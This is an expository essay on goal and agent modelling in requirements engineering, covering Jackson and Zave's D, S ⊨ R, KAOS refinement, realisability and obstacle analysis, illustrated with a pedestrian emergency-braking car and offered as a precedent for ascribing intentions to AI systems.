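# Goal and actor models in requirements engineering as a precedent for modelling the intentions of AI systems

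## What requirements engineering is and why it began to model goals

Requirements engineering is the part of software development in which people find out, write down and check what a system must achieve in its environment. Axel van Lamsweerde (2000), in *Requirements Engineering in the Year 00*, divides the work into three tasks: identifying the goals of the planned system, turning those goals into services and constraints, and assigning responsibility for them to humans, devices and software.

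Before about 1990, diagrams in requirements engineering mostly showed activities, data and objects, but not the reasons behind them. Since then, methods such as KAOS, i* and Tropos have let engineers describe people, organisations, devices and programs as parties with goals, responsibilities and dependencies on one another. People now describe AI systems in much the same way, often with no agreed way of checking whether the description is right. Requirements engineers have some thirty years' experience of writing down goals for things that may not, in any deep sense, have them, so their methods are a precedent worth examining.

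### Requirements, specifications and domain properties

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out much of the field's basic vocabulary in a series of papers in the 1990s. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood elementary matters such as control and what it means to refine a requirement.

They start by dividing the world in two. The machine is the computer with the software that the developers will write. The environment is the part of the world where people will notice the machine's effects. For a lift controller, Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, counts the floors, the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers as environment. The two sides touch only at events and states that they share, such as a sensor at a floor switching on. Three kinds of statement then need separate names:

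- A **requirement** is a condition on the environment that the customer wants the machine to help bring about.
- A **domain property** is a condition on the environment that holds whatever the machine does.
- A **specification** is a condition on the shared events and states that the machine must satisfy by itself.

Jackson borrows two terms from grammar here. Requirements and specifications are optative (they express wishes), and domain properties are indicative (they express facts).

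*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses a zoo turnstile to show why the difference matters. The zoo's requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The software cannot enforce this directly, because it receives no signal when a visitor enters. It does receive a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. The turnstile's mechanics ensure that visitors must push the barrier to enter and cannot push it while it is locked. A specification that mentions only coins, pushes and locks can therefore enforce a requirement about entries.

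Jackson and Zave set three rules for a specification. It must mention only events and states that the machine shares with the environment and constrain only those that the machine controls, and its conditions must refer to the past, not the future.

Zave and Jackson tie the three kinds of statement together in one relation, in the notation that Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use:

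**D, S ⊨ R**

The formula means that wherever the domain properties D hold and the machine satisfies the specification S, the requirements R also hold. Other authors write E or K for D, and ⊢ ("one can deduce") for ⊨ ("guarantees"). Jackson calls this an entailment rather than an implication. The implication "if D and S, then R" might merely happen to be true of the world, in which case somebody would have to discover it as a further fact about the environment. Entailment requires that R follow from D and S with no further knowledge. Engineers can therefore check their work by attempting the deduction. If they cannot complete it, they have left something out, often a belief about the environment that nobody wrote down. The statements must also be consistent with one another, because anything follows from a contradiction.

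According to *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), Zave and Jackson consider requirements engineering complete once engineers have a suitable D and S for their R. Implementing S is then largely a technical matter.

A valid deduction can still end in an accident if D is false. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* repeats Jackson's example of an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw on a rainy day. The braking logic may have relied on the unstated domain property that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. That property is false when a plane slides on a film of water. Van Lamsweerde says only that the incident "might have resulted" from this, but the example shows how software can meet its specification while the requirement fails.

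### A car that brakes for pedestrians

One example is a car with four relevant parts. A camera faces forward. A pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures, takes the camera's frames and outputs whether a pedestrian is in the car's path. A brake controller, written as a few ordinary rules, sends the signal for emergency braking. A driver steers, brakes in normal traffic, and can cancel an automatic stop by pressing the accelerator. Bennaceur and colleagues use nearly the same system, without the driver. The machine here is the detector and the controller. Everything else, including the camera and the driver, belongs to the environment.

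*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives a published example of such a requirement. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system with a machine-learned component, and its system safety requirement is to begin emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian on a collision course is imminent. Without the "if", the car may hit a pedestrian, and without the "only if", it may brake suddenly when there is no pedestrian to avoid, which SMIRK's developers call ghost braking. They rate ghost braking as potentially fatal too, and note that the driver would have no chance to counteract it.

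Five short names are enough to state D, S and R for the example car:

- *danger*: a pedestrian is in the car's path, and the car will hit that person unless it brakes now
- *image*: the camera's recent frames show such a pedestrian
- *report*: the detector outputs "pedestrian in path"
- *command*: the controller sends the signal for emergency braking
- *braking*: the car makes an automatic emergency stop

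With ↔ for "exactly when", the three parts are:

- **R:** danger ↔ braking
- **D:** danger ↔ image, and command ↔ braking
- **S:** image ↔ report, and report ↔ command

The deduction substitutes equivalents along the chain danger ↔ image ↔ report ↔ command ↔ braking, so D and S together entail R (D, S ⊨ R). Van Lamsweerde derives the specification of an automatic handbrake in the same way, by replacing things in the world with their counterparts at the interface.

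R breaks two of Jackson and Zave's rules for specifications, which requirements don't have to follow. It mentions pedestrians, though the machine receives only pixels, and it refers to the future ("will hit"). The specification has to replace these terms with ones a program can compute from frames it already has, such as an estimate of the time left before a collision.

The two statements in D combine very different assumptions. Some are physics, such as how stopping distance grows with speed. Others are what van Lamsweerde calls domain hypotheses, which usually hold but need not. One is that nobody uses the car in thick fog. (Bennaceur and colleagues list the visibility of the crossing as a domain property of their system.) The statement "command ↔ braking" also holds only if the driver keeps off the accelerator during an emergency stop. Van Lamsweerde calls this last kind of assumption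 an expectation, a demand that engineers place on someone the machine cannot compel. Engineers can look up physics in a table, but they may need training, a warning light or a design change to make an expectation hold.

Some parts of S are also harder to implement than others. A programmer can write "report ↔ command" in a line or two of code and prove the code correct, but nobody can do the same for "image ↔ report". Jackson asks that a programmer be able to evaluate a specification's conditions from the history of shared events alone, and there is no known formula over pixel values for "these frames show a pedestrian". The word "pedestrian" is itself hard to apply. Jackson warns against everyday words that seem clear until somebody has to apply them, such as "flight", which may or may not include a cancelled flight. It is similarly unclear whether a person pushing a bicycle or a child on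 a scooter counts as a pedestrian. Developers train the detector on examples and measure how often it errs, and Bennaceur and colleagues accordingly describe S as often underspecified in systems of this kind. For the example car, then, implementing S is the hard part, and Zave and Jackson would declare requirements engineering complete too early.

People want R because no pedestrian should come to harm. That is a further requirement, and it follows from R only if we also assume that a car which brakes at the moment of danger stops in time. Van Lamsweerde describes engineers chaining such arguments upwards, from specifications to requirements to higher concerns. Moving up the chain explains why something is wanted, and moving down explains how to achieve it. Engineers needed to record these explanations, but for a long time their models had no place for them.

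### From processes to agents that have a choice

Eric Yu, the University of Toronto researcher behind i*, describes the history of requirements models as a series of abandoned assumptions. The first models were of processes. In the Structured Analysis and Design Technique of the 1970s, an analyst drew activities and the data flowing between them, broke each activity into smaller ones, and checked that the outputs of one matched the inputs of the next. For the braking car, the diagram would show the steps of capturing a frame, detecting, deciding and braking. Yu writes in *Agent-Oriented Modeling for the Age of AI* that this approach assumes an analyst who can see the process from end to end, redesign any part of it, and optimise the whole. In the car example, the analyst would have to be able to redesign the driver too.

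Object models no longer assumed an analyst who sees and controls everything. Each object keeps its own data, hides them from other objects and makes its decisions locally. The language RML, which had classes and logical assertions, anticipated much of this approach, and UML later made it standard. In an object model, the brake controller would hold a threshold for how many seconds before impact it brakes. The model would not record why the threshold has that value, or that raising it would mean fewer missed pedestrians but more ghost braking. According to Yu, the criteria for decisions remained with the analysts.

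Goal models include those criteria, which engineers had assumed could stay outside the model. The threshold is now linked to two conflicting goals, and an engineer can look for other ways to serve them, perhaps by warning the driver earlier or limiting the car's speed near crossings. Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* lists uses of goals that include eliciting, negotiating and modifying requirements. Yu, in *Agent-Oriented Modelling*, considers the move to goal models a large change because models that had contained only entities and activities now attributed goals to parties in the world. Engineers still assumed that they could identify goals for the system as a whole and settle everyone's differences about them.

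The idea of a party with a choice came from research on composite systems, which consist of software, people and devices. Martin Feather was among its pioneers, and Jackson traces the field's use of the word "agent" partly to a 1987 paper of his. Yu credits this research with first recognising that engineers should view a system and its surroundings as agents that have choice and can limit each other's freedom. "Choice" here need not involve a mind. Jackson and Zave define control of an event as the power to perform it spontaneously, when nothing else rules it out. Visitors control pushes on the turnstile, because if no visitors come there are no pushes, whatever the software does. Citing Feather, Jackson and Zave also hold that either the machine or its surroundings controls an event, never both. If a machine and a person can both cause what looks like the same event, the engineer should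 split it into two. For this reason, braking by pedal and braking by command are different events in the car example, and R concerns only braking by command.

Jackson distinguishes an agent's given properties, which are facts about it, from the properties somebody wants it to show. The driver's reaction time is a fact, while watching the road is a demand. The detector's actual rate of missed pedestrians is a fact, while "image ↔ report" is a demand. A writer who states facts and demands in the same grammatical mood will eventually mistake one for the other.

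KAOS adopted agents and kept system-wide goals, which an engineer refines until a single agent can be responsible for each. Yu's i* replaced system-wide goals with separate goals for each actor, so a carmaker who wants few complaints about ghost braking and a pedestrian who wants to cross the road need not share a purpose. Yu's account is tidy and ends at his own method, so I read it with some caution. He acknowledges that the structured techniques stayed in wide use, and that richer models take more effort to fill in and validate.

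### Goals ascribed from outside

Assigning goals to a brake controller in a model raises the question of whether a brake controller can have goals. Two ideas from outside software engineering shaped the usual answer.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a level of description above the program in *The Knowledge Level* (1982). Engineers already described computers at several levels, from circuits through logic to the symbols in a program, each with its own laws. At the knowledge level, an observer describes only an agent's goals, possible actions and knowledge, without referring to data structures. The observer predicts behaviour from the single principle that the agent will select an action it knows will lead to one of its goals. Newell accepted that these predictions are incomplete, because the principle does not determine which action the agent will select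 when several would serve the goal. Yu writes that i* adapted Newell's agent.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a related position by asking how people predict things. *The Intentional Stance* (1987), which develops work he began around 1970, distinguishes three strategies. Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of nature. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will work as its designers intended. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Each strategy takes less work than the one before it but carries a greater risk of error. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer, whose next move is far easier to guess by asking what a good player would do than by tracing its circuits.

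From the physical stance, the car brakes because light falls on a sensor, a chip performs a very large number of multiplications, a current opens a valve, and pads press on discs. A prediction made this way would hold even for a faulty car, but nobody could work it out in time to use it. From the design stance, the detector is there to report pedestrians and the controller is there to brake when it receives a report, so the car will stop if somebody steps off the kerb. This prediction takes a second to work out, but it fails whenever a part does not do its job. An observer can read the controller's rules, but the detector has only a statement of purpose and a set of test results.

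An observer taking the intentional stance ascribes to the car the goal of not hitting people and the belief that somebody is ahead, and predicts that it will brake. This works well in the simple case, and it also explains ghost braking as the result of a false belief. But it predicts too much. A driver with that goal would also slow down beside a parked van in case a child ran out, or sound the horn. The example car does neither, because its parts only detect and brake.

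A worse difficulty is that an observer can make the car's goal fit any behaviour by supplying a belief after each event. If the car stops when nobody is there, the observer can say it believed somebody was, and if it hits a pedestrian, that it believed the road was clear. Dennett's safeguard is to require that an ascription predict behaviour, so one that needs constant revision is no longer useful. The test in i* is looser, since Yu's *Agent Orientation as a Modelling Paradigm* lets the modeller attribute goals to anything if doing so helps the analysis.

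Engineers use goals for more than prediction. They have to decide which part of a system is responsible for meeting a goal, notice when that part has failed, and sometimes refuse to install it. "The car has the goal of not hitting people" is not enough by itself for any of those decisions, whereas "image ↔ report" can at least be tested. What must an engineer add to a goal ascribed to a machine before she can use it?

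## KAOS: refining a goal until one agent can be made responsible for it

KAOS, one of the earliest goal-modelling methods, requires an engineer to state which histories of the system would satisfy a goal and to name one party that can bring those histories about by itself. She keeps splitting the goal into smaller ones until she can do both for each one.

Dardenne, Fickas and van Lamsweerde (1991), in *Goal-directed concept acquisition in requirements elicitation*, proposed building the model of a planned system from its goals, agents and responsibilities, although these usually don't appear in the final formal specification. Two years later they published the full method, KAOS, in *Goal-Directed Requirements Acquisition*. Van Lamsweerde expands the name as "Keep All Objectives Satisfied".

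Van Lamsweerde's *Requirements Engineering* defines a goal in KAOS as a statement of intent that the system should satisfy through the cooperation of its agents. "System" means the software together with its surroundings. Agents are the system's active parts, and in the braking car they are the camera, detector, controller, brakes and driver. The road is not an agent because it can't be made responsible for a goal.

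### Asking why and how

Engineers rarely receive a clear list of goals, so they find goals by negating complaints about the current system and by searching documents and interview transcripts for words that signal intent. For each goal, they ask "why?" to find the parent goals it serves and "how?" to find subgoals that would achieve it.

Suppose a carmaker's brief requires automatic braking when a pedestrian is in the path. Asking why the car should brake leads to the goal that it hits nobody. Asking how it can brake in time leads to subgoals about noticing the pedestrian and applying the brakes. Asking how else the car could meet the parent goal leads to options that the brief left out, such as an earlier warning. Engineers work in both directions, and van Lamsweerde calls it a common misunderstanding that goal-oriented methods are only top-down.

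The result is a graph with two kinds of branching. In an AND-refinement, the subgoals together achieve the parent. In an OR-refinement, each branch is a different way to achieve the parent, such as using a camera or using a radar, and so describes a different system. Beginners confuse OR-refinement with a division into cases, such as braking by day and braking by night. The car needs both, so they belong in an AND-refinement.

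Engineers then state each goal more exactly. The requirement danger ↔ braking leaves out time, and no real car brakes in the same instant that danger arises. KAOS therefore treats a goal as a condition on histories, where a history is a sequence of states and each state gives every variable a value. A goal divides the possible histories into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. Engineers write the condition in temporal logic, which adds a few symbols to ordinary logic:

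- P ⇒ Q means that at every moment, if P holds then Q holds.
- ◊ P means that P holds at some time in the future, and ◊≤d P that it does so within d units of time.
- ○ P means that P holds in the next state.
- P W Q means that P goes on holding unless Q comes to hold.

A verb in front of a goal's name shows its pattern, so people who don't read the logic can still tell what kind of goal it is.

| Verb | Pattern | Example |
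|---|---|---|
| Achieve | C ⇒ ◊ T | danger ⇒ ◊≤d braking |
| Maintain | C ⇒ T | the brake lights are on throughout an automatic stop |
| Avoid | C ⇒ ¬T | if there has been no danger for the last d units, the car is not braking |

The car's requirement is now two goals, an Achieve goal against missed pedestrians and an Avoid goal against ghost braking. The deadline also means danger has to be redefined. It used to mean that the car will hit somebody unless it brakes now, but under that definition a car that takes time d to respond would always respond too late. Danger now has to mean that the car will hit somebody unless it brakes within d.

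Some goals don't fit any of these patterns. "Few drivers find the braking annoying" is a softgoal, which means it has no sharp line between success and failure. KAOS engineers use softgoals to choose between OR-branches. The logic is optional, and engineers mostly use it for the critical parts of a system.

### When a refinement is correct

An AND-refinement of a goal G into subgoals G1, …, Gn, given the domain properties Dom, is correct under three conditions:

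- **Entailment:** G1, …, Gn, Dom ⊨ G. The subgoals and the domain properties guarantee the parent.
- **Minimality:** if an engineer removes any one subgoal, the rest no longer guarantee the parent.
- **Consistency:** the subgoals and the domain properties don't contradict one another.

KAOS applies Zave and Jackson's entailment, D, S ⊨ R, at every branching of the graph, so that the goals at the bottom, together with the domain properties, guarantee the one at the top. A draft may contain incomplete refinements, in which the subgoals help achieve the parent goal but don't guarantee it. However, van Lamsweerde considers complete refinements essential for any goal with a clear-cut test of success, because every gap is a requirement that nobody has written down.

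Minimality excludes subgoals that sound sensible but aren't needed to prove the parent goal. "The car sounds its horn" might be a good idea, but it doesn't help prove that the car brakes in time. If the engineer wants the horn, she has to find a parent goal it serves, perhaps that the pedestrian steps back. Van Lamsweerde applies a related criterion, due to Yue, to whole sets of requirements. A requirement is pertinent if the proof of at least one goal uses it.

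Consistency is easy to satisfy and guarantees less than one might hope. Take the goal that the driver stays in control, so that the car never brakes automatically while she presses the accelerator. This doesn't contradict danger ⇒ ◊≤d braking, since both hold in every history where she keeps her foot off the pedal during danger. They clash only if danger arises and she keeps pressing. KAOS engineers call such goals divergent, look for the boundary condition that sets them against each other, and usually weaken one. For the example car they would weaken the braking goal:

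danger ⇒ ◊≤d (braking ∨ accelerator pressed)

Van Lamsweerde's rule of thumb is that safety goals take priority when goals conflict. The override follows this rule only if the driver's control also counts as a safety goal. That is plausible, since she may know that the car is about to brake unnecessarily on a fast road.

### A pattern that exposes a missing subgoal

Proving entailment in temporal logic is slow, and few engineers are trained for it. Robert Darimont and van Lamsweerde addressed this in 1996 with a library of refinement patterns. A specialist proves each pattern correct once, and engineers then only have to match their goals to it.

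The simplest pattern splits a goal at a milestone. To guarantee P ⇒ ◊ Q, it is enough to guarantee P ⇒ ◊ R and R ⇒ ◊ Q for some intermediate condition R.

Another pattern, by cases, is less obvious. Van Lamsweerde's example is a railway whose track is divided into blocks, each with a signal. The goal is that a train on one block eventually reaches the next:

on block b ⇒ ◊ on block b+1

Two subgoals come to mind at once. A train on block b whose next signal shows "go" eventually moves on, and for any train on block b the next signal eventually shows "go". Most readers would accept that as a complete argument. The pattern, however, has three subgoals:

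- P ∧ R ⇒ ◊ Q
- P ⇒ ◊ R
- P ⇒ P W Q

Here P is "on block b", Q is "on block b+1", and R is "the next signal shows go". The missing third subgoal is that the train waits on its block until it moves to the next one. Without it, the train might roll backwards before the signal changes. The signal would then show "go" with no train on block b, and the parent goal would fail even though both obvious subgoals held.

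The same gap can easily occur in the car example. Suppose that the detector needs five good frames before it can report a pedestrian. An engineer writes that the detector reports once it has five frames, and that it eventually gets five frames whenever a pedestrian is in the picture. Comparing these with the pattern shows that she also needs image ⇒ image W report, which means that the pedestrian stays in the picture until the detector reports. Somebody who steps out, passes behind a parked van and reappears in front of the car breaks that condition, and improving how the detector handles complete sequences would not help. The pattern shows the engineer that her argument depends on the condition, but not whether the condition is true.

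### Whether one agent can realise the goal

Engineers could refine goals indefinitely, but they stop once each remaining goal can be assigned to a single agent. For about ten years, KAOS had no exact definition of when an agent can take on a goal. Letier and van Lamsweerde gave one in 2002 in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*.

KAOS describes an agent by the variables it monitors, the variables it controls, and a transition system. The transition system specifies the possible starting values of the controlled variables and which values the agent may choose next, given everything it has monitored and done so far. Several agents may monitor the same variable, but at most one may control it. A run is an infinite sequence of system states that the transition system allows.

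If an agent is responsible for a goal, its runs must all lie within the histories that satisfy the goal:

RUN(agent) ⊆ HIST(G)

To be a candidate for that responsibility, the agent must be able to realise the goal, and the test for this is stricter. There must exist some transition system for the agent with

RUN(agent) = HIST(G)

The equals sign rules out agents that meet a goal only by being more restrictive than the goal requires. Suppose the goal is that a mine pump's switch is on whenever the water is high, and the pump controller controls the switch but cannot monitor the water level. The controller could still meet the goal by leaving the switch on forever. Letier and van Lamsweerde exclude this solution because the goal also permits histories in which the switch is off while the water is low, and this controller cannot allow exactly the permitted histories. The equality likewise excludes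 a brake controller with no camera that satisfies danger ⇒ ◊≤d braking by never releasing the brakes.

The strictness applies to what the agent could do. Once engineers have assigned it several goals, its actual behaviour will normally be narrower than any one of them requires.

Comparing infinite sets of runs by hand is impractical, so Letier and van Lamsweerde proved an equivalent test. An agent cannot realise a goal if and only if at least one of five faults is present.

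| Fault | How it could arise in the car | A remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of monitorability | The controller must brake when somebody is in the path, but it receives only the detector's reports | Introduce a variable that stands in for the real one, and a goal that keeps the two in agreement |
| Lack of controllability | The detector must stop the car, but it can only issue reports | Introduce a milestone the agent does control, and give the rest to another agent |
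| Reference to the future | The controller must brake whenever a collision would otherwise follow | Replace the future event with a present sign of it, such as a short estimated time to collision |
| External unachievability | A child steps out closer than the car can stop | Exclude the case from the goal, or add a goal that prevents it, such as low speed beside parked cars |
| Unbounded achievement | The controller must brake "eventually" after a report, so no finite record can show that it failed | Add a deadline |

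A goal can refer to the future in a less obvious way, by requiring a controlled variable to depend on a monitored variable's value at the same instant. An agent cannot meet such a goal, because its rule only determines the next state. This alone makes "The doors are closed whenever the train is moving" unrealisable. "report ↔ command" is unrealisable for the same reason, but becomes realisable if the engineer writes that the command follows in the next state.

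Real goals often have several faults at once. In one of Letier and van Lamsweerde's two case studies, the London Ambulance Service, the goal was that within three minutes of an urgent call, an available ambulance that could reach the scene within eleven minutes should be on its way. The dispatching software could not realise this goal because it had no access to the true location of the incident or the ambulances, it could not drive an ambulance, and sometimes there might be no ambulance near enough.

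Each repair added something to the model. A control assistant fills in an incident form that represents the incident, and she is responsible for its accuracy. The software issues an allocation order as a milestone, and the ambulance staff respond to it. A further goal requires that a free ambulance always be within eleven minutes of every location. This last repair is the weakest because it moves the impossible part from the software's goal to a goal about the size of the fleet. Still, someone with a budget can now argue about it, which was hard to do while it was hidden in a software requirement.

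### The braking car, agent by agent

Letier and van Lamsweerde illustrate a full chain with a landing aircraft, where the goal is to enable reverse thrust when the plane is moving on the runway. The autopilot cannot monitor this movement, so they use the turning of the wheels instead, relying on the same domain property as in the Warsaw example. The autopilot cannot monitor the wheels either, so they introduce a sensor pulse and make the sensor responsible for the accuracy goal that the pulse is on exactly when the wheels are turning. The autopilot is left with a goal it can realise, which is to enable reverse thrust after a pulse.

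The car has the same structure. A customer would naturally ask that the detector detect every pedestrian in the car's path. The detector cannot realise this, because it monitors only pixels. The engineer therefore uses *image* as the stand-in and splits the customer's goal in two:

- **Visibility assumption:** danger ⇒ ◊≤d1 image
- **Accuracy goal:** image ⇒ ◊≤d2 report

The milestone pattern guarantees that the two subgoals together imply danger ⇒ ◊≤d1+d2 report. The other direction needs two matching subgoals, that the frames show a pedestrian only if there is one and that the detector reports only what the frames show. A life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the back of a bus violates the visibility subgoal, and a detector that reports a litter bin as a pedestrian violates the accuracy subgoal.

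This split changes what engineers can learn from an accident. If the car hits somebody in fog and the stored frames are grey, the visibility assumption was false and the detector met its goal. If the frames show a woman in daylight and the detector reported nothing, the detector violated its goal. Accident statistics would count both cases as a missed pedestrian, but the first might call for keeping the car off foggy roads and the second for changing the detector.

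The engineer still has to refine the visibility assumption and the last link from command to braking. The Achieve side of the model then has six leaves.

| Leaf of the refinement | Responsible | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hides a pedestrian whom the car is about to hit | nobody | domain hypothesis |
| The frames show a pedestrian in clear view within d1 | camera | expectation |
| The detector reports a pedestrian in the frames within d2 | detector | requirement |
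| After a report, the command is on in the next state | controller | requirement |
| The driver keeps off the accelerator while the command is on | driver | expectation |
| The car brakes within d3 of a command if the accelerator stays free | brakes | expectation |

If d is at least d1 + d2 + d3 plus one step for the controller, the six leaves entail danger ⇒ ◊≤d braking. The entailment fails if any leaf is removed.

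The last column labels a goal a **requirement** if it is assigned to an agent in the software to be built, and an **expectation** if it is assigned to an agent in the software's surroundings. In van Lamsweerde's train example, it is a requirement that the doors stay closed while the speed isn't zero, and an expectation that passengers get in when the doors open at a station. Older KAOS papers call expectations "assumptions", a name also used for statements like the one about visibility. The two need different treatment because an engineer can train a driver or buy a better camera, whereas no agent can be made responsible for fog. The third row of the table follows the rule mechanically, although it is open to dispute whether "requirement" is the right word for a goal assigned to a detector trained on data.

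The realisability test also applies to people, and the driver fails it. She cannot monitor the command, which is a signal in a wire. A warning tone could alert her to it, but she would then have to lift her foot the instant the tone began, which is the same fault as in the train doors. Her leaf goal needs a deadline that allows for human reaction time, and the engineer must either add that time to d or let the command override a pedal that is already down.

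The detector satisfies Letier and van Lamsweerde's test. It monitors the frames and controls the report, *image* is defined as a condition on the frames, and the goal has a deadline and doesn't refer to the future. A rule that maps exactly the right frames to reports therefore exists mathematically. But the test doesn't require that anybody be able to write the rule down, and writing it is the hard part of building the detector.

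Letier and van Lamsweerde allow accuracy goals with tolerances and delays. A tolerance suits a measured quantity, such as a distance that may be off by half a metre. It helps less with a yes-or-no report that is wrong once in ten thousand times, because a single miss violates image ⇒ ◊≤d2 report.

Engineers can also assign the same goals differently. For example, they could make the driver responsible for noticing pedestrians and the software responsible only for sounding a warning. The assignments differ in how much of the driving they automate, and KAOS keeps the alternatives in one graph, where people can compare them before anyone writes code.

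### From responsibility to operations

To implement a responsibility, a programmer needs to know which operations the program should have and when it must or may perform them. Letier and van Lamsweerde's *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals* gives rules for deriving both from the goals.

An operation's basic description covers only the change it makes, not when to make it. The controller's *send* operation turns the command from off to on, and *withdraw* turns it from on to off. The engineer specifies when to perform an operation by attaching conditions that serve particular goals. A required trigger condition obliges the controller to perform the operation when the condition becomes true. A required precondition permits the controller to perform the operation only while the condition is true.

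The goal that a command follows every report requires one condition on each operation. The controller must send the command when there is a report, and may withdraw it only when there is none. People tend to forget the second condition. Without it, the controller could send the command and then withdraw it in the next state while the detector was still reporting a pedestrian, which would break the goal. For the Avoid goal, that no command comes without a report, the conditions are reversed. The controller may send the command only when there is a report, and must withdraw it when there is none.

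Each condition is labelled with the goal it serves, so the engineer can trace a contradiction back to its source. Suppose that, after complaints about ghost braking, somebody adds a condition that the controller may send only after three reports in a row. At the first report, the controller is now both obliged and forbidden to send. This breaks a KAOS consistency rule: whenever an operation is possible and obligatory, it must also be permitted. A tool can check the rule mechanically, and a violation leads back to a conflict between goals. Here the carmaker has to settle the conflict between stopping early and avoiding needless stops. In code, the same change might have been only a constant raised from one to three, which would not show the conflict.

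### An obligation, and no wants

KAOS engineers describe their agents in terms normally used for people. Goals are statements of intent, agents have choices, and van Lamsweerde writes that a responsible agent is "committed" to restricting its behaviour. A reader might conclude that modelling a brake controller in KAOS means attributing intentions to it.

Under KAOS's formal definitions, an agent can be responsible for a goal without intending it. Responsibility means that the agent's runs lie within the histories that satisfy the goal, whatever is inside the agent. A controller, a relay and a well-trained person could all satisfy the same formula. The intent belongs to the stakeholder who asked for the goal, whom KAOS can record in an attribute called the goal's owner. In van Lamsweerde's railway example, passengers own the goal of more frequent trains and the company owns the goal of more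 passengers. Drivers, tracking systems and station computers are responsible for the subgoals.

KAOS can also record what agents want separately from what they are responsible for, using wish links between agents and goals. One of its heuristics is to avoid assigning a goal to an agent whose wishes conflict with it. This heuristic is needed because an agent can be responsible for a goal without wanting it. Library borrowers, for example, are responsible for returning books within two weeks but would rather keep them as long as they need them. Later versions can also record agents' beliefs, which engineers use when they analyse threats. Even so, Lapouchnian (2004), in *Modeling Mental States in Requirements Engineering*, considers it a gap that formal goal-oriented methods offer no means of reasoning about what agents want and know.

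Choice is the one concept that is hard to fit with this reading. An agent with no choice could not restrict its behaviour, so assigning it a goal would be pointless. But choice here means only that more than one next state is open before the engineer adds her conditions. The controller can choose whether to send only in the sense that a blank program could do either.

An obligation is less useful than a want for predicting behaviour. Knowing that the detector ought to report everyone in the frames doesn't let anyone predict how often it will, and test results would give a better forecast. An obligation is more useful when something goes wrong. An engineer with a KAOS model has a formula, a recorded history that violates it, and the name of the one agent responsible, so she can't explain a collision away by attributing a false belief to the agent, as an observer taking the intentional stance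 can.

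## Obstacles and attackers: modelling how goals fail

After a collision, an engineer can use a KAOS model to trace it to the agent that violated its goal. To find failures earlier, she has to ask what could stop an agent from meeting each goal. Van Lamsweerde and Letier give a procedure for this in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000). They observe that first drafts of goals are nearly always too ideal. For example, the designers of a journal's reviewing system may write that every review comes back within four weeks, although reviewers mix up deadlines and lose manuscripts.

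### When a condition counts as an obstacle

An obstacle is a condition that prevents a goal from being met. Colin Potts had introduced the idea informally in 1995, and van Lamsweerde and Letier gave it an exact definition. A condition O is an obstacle to a goal G, given the domain properties Dom, if it passes two tests:

- **Obstruction:** O, Dom ⊨ ¬G. Wherever the obstacle occurs and the domain properties hold, the goal fails.
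- **Domain consistency:** O does not contradict Dom, so the obstacle occurs in at least one possible history.

The consistency test rules out failures that cannot happen. Suppose an alarm must sound whenever a device is running and its pressure is too low. The alarm would violate this goal if it stayed silent at low pressure while the device was both running and starting up, but the device can't be in both modes at once, so the engineer can ignore this case.

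The same test can exclude failures that do happen. If the engineer of the braking car has listed "nobody uses the car in thick fog" among the domain properties, then a foggy drive contradicts Dom and doesn't count as an obstacle. She can avoid this by keeping Dom for facts that nobody can break, such as physics, and treating hypotheses about people's behaviour as goals that may fail. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's method allows this because it covers assumptions about the surroundings as well as requirements on the software, but the engineer has to sort the statements herself.

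For safety goals she also wants to know whether her list of obstacles is complete. It is complete if the absence of every obstacle on it guarantees the goal:

¬O1, …, ¬On, Dom ⊨ G

Van Lamsweerde and Letier return to the landing aircraft and the assumption that its wheels turn whenever it moves on the runway. Wheels turn only if they are out, are not blocked and are not aquaplaning, which gives three obstacles. The list is complete only if Dom also contains the converse, that a moving plane's wheels do turn when they meet all three conditions. Completeness is therefore relative to what the engineer knows about the domain. If something else can stop a wheel and nobody has thought of it, she can prove the list complete and still have missed an obstacle.

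### Working backwards from a negated goal

Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend looking for obstacles to the goals at the bottom of the graph, where each goal is the responsibility of a single agent. High-level goals have only vague obstacles, and people find it easier to refine what they want than what they don't want.

One of the car's bottom-level goals is that the camera's frames show a pedestrian in clear view within d1 of the moment danger arises. In the simpler form danger ⇒ ◊≤d1 image, the search for obstacles runs as follows, where □≤d P means that P holds at every moment for the next d units of time:

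1. Negate the goal. This gives ◊ (danger ∧ □≤d1 ¬image): at some time there is danger, and no frame shows the pedestrian for the whole of d1.
2. Find a domain property that states what the target needs, such as image ⇒ lens clear. Turned round, it reads ¬lens clear ⇒ ¬image.
3. Put the cause in place of the effect. The result is ◊ (danger ∧ □≤d1 ¬lens clear), a lens that stays covered while somebody is in the path.
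4. Check that this can happen, for instance by telling a story in which a lorry throws mud on the lens just before a crossing.
5. Return to step 2 with another property, such as the need for enough light or for air without thick fog.

The engineer can also apply the steps to the new obstacle and ask what keeps a lens clear. She stops when she can picture the failure and see what to do about it. She doesn't need a full list of domain properties before she begins, because in step 2 she can ask the experts what must be true for the camera to see anybody.

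As with refinement, van Lamsweerde and Letier offer a library of patterns, which they proved correct with a verification tool. They also give rules of thumb for everyday use. If an agent needs a piece of information, for example, the information may be missing, late or wrong. It may be wrong because someone supplied a false value, it has gone out of date, or the agent has confused two things or two units. Pilots sometimes mistake which mode the cockpit software is in, and a driver could likewise think automatic braking is on after switching it off.

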